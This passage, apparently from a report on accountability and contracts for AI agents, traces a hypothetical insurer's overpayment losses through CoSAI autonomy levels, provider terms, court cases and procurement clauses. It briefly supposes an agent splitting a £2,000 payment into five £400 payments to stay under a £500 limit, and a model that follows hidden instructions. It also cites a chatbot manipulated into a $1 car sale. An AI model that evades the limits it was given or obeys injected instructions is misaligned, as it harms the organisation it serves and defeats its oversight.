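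At L2, responsibility depends largely on what the approval screen showed the handler. If it showed only the suggested payment, the application company built a poor approval step and has to answer for it. If it showed the invoice total beside the payment, the application company has a good defence. CoSAI makes the insurer accountable for training its users. The logs might show that this handler approved 300 payments in seven and a half hours, or one every 90 seconds, and few people could read a claim file in that time.

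At L4, no handler saw the payment. The application company has to explain why its guardrails let a payment exceed the invoice, and the company that supplies the agent platform shares accountability. The insurer has to explain why it let the assistant pay based on an invoice alone. Losses can also grow faster than at L2, where payments wait for a handler. If fraudsters sent 50 such invoices on a Friday night, the insurer could lose £20,000 by Monday.

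The evidence CoSAI requires would help establish which safeguard failed. At L4, full action logs would show what the assistant read before it paid, and kill-switch records would show whether anyone could have stopped it over the weekend. But CoSAI doesn't specify how to divide the £20,000, so the two suppliers, who are jointly accountable, would be left to argue about their shares.

### The organisation that grants the permissions

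Others would hold the insurer accountable at every level. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's scheme, for instance, an Agent Owner can't pass accountability on, no matter how autonomous the agent is. The insurer chose to move from L2 to L4, which saved its handlers time, and it could have moved back at any point. If suppliers covered losses at L4 but not at L2, the insurer would have a reason to choose L4 even for work that needs a person.

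Suppliers take a similar position in their contracts. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, customers decide what access, authority and instructions to give an agent, and are responsible for the actions it takes on their behalf. They must also provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make a business customer responsible for all activity under its account, and its consumer terms make users responsible for the actions Claude takes. One of CoSAI's co-chairs is from Anthropic, but the company's commercial terms don't include the shared accountability that CoSAI assigns to agent providers at L4.

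The argument from permissions is strong when the harm was a foreseeable result of the permission, but weaker when an agent gets around its limits. If the assistant split a £2,000 payment into five payments of £400 to stay under the £500 limit, the insurer would never have agreed to that, and the companies that built the agent were better placed to prevent it. theCUBE Research argues that, with agents, what a customer intends and authorises has become separate from what happens. It wants a model of accountability that also covers who can stop an agent, who can prove what it did and who pays.

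In a fair division, the insurer would answer to policyholders at every level. When the assistant breaks the limits the insurer set, the insurer would recover its losses from the application company, and it would need a contract that gives it that right.

### What courts have decided

The Air Canada ruling supports the first half of that division, since the airline was held responsible for its chatbot's mistake. But a chatbot that only answers questions is at L0, where CoSAI makes the organisation accountable anyway, so the ruling is little guide to whether the supplier of an L4 agent would share a loss.

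CoSAI also mentions a customer who manipulated a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. If the chatbot had been an agent with authority to complete sales, the dealership could have faced a dispute over the car as well as embarrassment.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US employment case, a job applicant alleged that Workday's screening software discriminated against him, and he sued Workday instead of the employers. Judge Lin let the claim proceed in 2024 on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she allowed it to go forward as a collective action for older applicants. Neither decision found that Workday had discriminated, but they suggest that a supplier whose software does part of a customer's job may have to defend itself in court against people it has no contract with.

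### What providers promise in their standard terms

The table compares the standard business terms of two large model providers with what the AI Controls Matrix and FINOS call for. For OpenAI's main agreement, it uses the May 2025 text. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page on a tracking site, quotes the same exit right from the version dated 1 January 2026 and reports the same liability cap. The personal data terms come from an addendum that took effect on 1 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2025).

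| Subject | What the frameworks ask for | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | A right to audit the supplier (AI Controls Matrix) | None in the main terms; a separate addendum covers personal data | The latest outside security audit report, once a year; one audit a year of personal-data handling, at the customer's expense |
| Model changes | Notice of updates that affect performance, and a way to revert (AI Controls Matrix) | 30 days' notice of most changes to the terms, but no promise of notice for a new model | Notice if an update materially reduces functionality; the customer has five business days to decide whether to leave |
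| Performance | Warranties that suit the risk (FINOS) | No warranty that outputs are accurate | The service will match its documentation in all material respects; no promise of accuracy |
| Liability cap | A limit that suits the risk (FINOS) | Fees from the previous 12 months | The same, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Cover for outsiders' claims | Protection against copyright claims (FINOS) | Intellectual property claims only | Intellectual property claims only |
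| Limits on use | A list of prohibited applications (AI Controls Matrix) | Usage policy and list of supported countries | Usage policies |

In both contracts, the cap doesn't apply to the provider's promise to cover intellectual property claims. Cohere, another model company, also limits its liability to 12 months' fees, according to a quotation in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms*.

Customers have limited rights to audit model providers. A customer may audit OpenAI only when necessary to confirm that OpenAI handles personal data as agreed, and OpenAI may offer a summary of its own audit reports instead where the law allows. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's main terms let a customer inspect red teaming records, but Anthropic can require customers to answer reasonable requests for information about how they use its service.

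The notice that OpenAI promises also may not cover updates that make a model less secure. If a new model summarises invoices as well as the old one but follows hidden instructions twice as often, the update may not have reduced functionality in the contract's sense, so OpenAI might not have to tell the application company.

A provider can also suspend service without accepting liability for the customer's losses. Anthropic's terms allow this if the law prohibits the service or if serving the customer would materially raise the cost of providing it. Under these terms, a customer couldn't recover its overtime costs after an outage like the one in June.

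Customers get even less protection for beta services. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for them to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less. For certain models, Anthropic may also keep and review prompts even if it has promised a customer not to retain them. An insurer that relies on such a promise should check which models the promise covers.

#### Following a loss through the contracts

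Suppose a model change leads the assistant to overpay 6,000 claims by an average of £40, which costs the insurer £240,000. The insurer's contract with the application company has the usual cap, which limits the company's liability to the fees paid over the past year, in this case £90,000. Even if the application company admits fault, the insurer bears at least £150,000.

The application company could try to recover its share from the model provider, but it would have to show that the provider had broken a promise. That would be difficult if the provider never promised accuracy. Both providers also exclude indirect losses, with some exceptions, so the parties might argue over whether overpayments to claimants count as direct losses. OpenAI makes one useful exception, for breaches of its promised security measures, but the overall cap still applies.

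If the assistant had underpaid people instead, they might sue. The providers' promises to cover outsiders' claims wouldn't help, because the dispute wouldn't involve intellectual property. OpenAI's customers must cover OpenAI against claims related to the applications they build, so the application company could end up paying for OpenAI's defence. Anthropic asks for less, mainly cover for claims about data the customer supplies or use that breaks Anthropic's rules.

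Insurance might fill some of these gaps, but insurers have begun to limit what they cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. An enterprise should check its policies before it moves an agent to L4, because it may have bought them when the software only answered questions.

### What larger buyers get

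US government agencies get better terms. In their version of the *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic warrants that it developed its services, and intends them to operate, in line with their model cards. Anthropic also promises that overall security won't materially decrease during an order. It generally can't impose a new usage policy partway through an order unless the agency buys more services or the law requires the change.

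OpenAI's agreement for federal agencies, which the government approved on 30 April 2026, removes OpenAI's right to suspend service over policy violations and gives agencies a partial refund if OpenAI discontinues something they have paid for. Federal agencies don't have to indemnify either company against third-party claims. But both companies kept the 12-month cap, adding a few exceptions such as fraud.

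Some of these differences come from law. Anthropic's version exempts agencies from the duty to cover Anthropic, citing the Anti-Deficiency Act, which restricts agencies from committing money that Congress hasn't provided. The model-card warranty looks more like the result of bargaining, since the terms don't tie it to a statute.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for federal agencies, drafted a clause called *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) that contracting officers would have had to include in contracts for AI. The clause would have overridden sellers' own terms on AI and added requirements on performance and on managing changes, according to *AI for Government* (2026), a March summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

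GSA softened its proposed AI contract clause in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the revised draft dropped a licence to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose". It also exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties and capped a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August, the date of *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) by the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell to the government.

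In the March draft, the "contractor" was the company that signed with GSA. That company may be a reseller, so the government, like the insurer, may have no direct contract with the company that trained the model.

European public bodies can start from the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a working document that doesn't represent the Commission's official position. According to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, the clauses include detailed audit terms, disclosure of performance metrics and two-way indemnities related to data. JD Supra's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* points out that they don't settle general liability. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* adds that they are non-binding and that the market has no standard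 approach to AI contracts. A private insurer could still borrow the audit wording.

### Which duties a customer can enforce

A customer that buys directly from either provider can enforce some important promises. Neither provider may train on the customer's data without permission, and both must cover certain intellectual property claims. OpenAI must also report personal-data breaches without undue delay. But the standard terms don't entitle the customer to red team results, a bill of materials or notice of every model change, and they leave the customer responsible for what its agents do.

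The insurer has no contract with the model provider, so it would need matching promises from the application company.

Much of this division comes from bargaining power and little from the frameworks. A framework gives a buyer a good list of things to ask for, but the buyer needs leverage to get them. Law also matters. OpenAI offers even small customers an audit of its data handling because data protection law can require one, while the US government, with far more buying power, still accepted the 12-month cap.

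The insurer probably has more leverage with the application company, especially if it is one of that company's larger customers. It could ask the company to accept liability for losses from wrong payments up to three times the insurer's yearly fees. In the example above, this would raise the limit from £90,000 to £270,000, which would cover the whole £240,000 if the application company was at fault. The application company would probably charge more, and the insurer could compare the increase with the cost of having a handler approve every payment.
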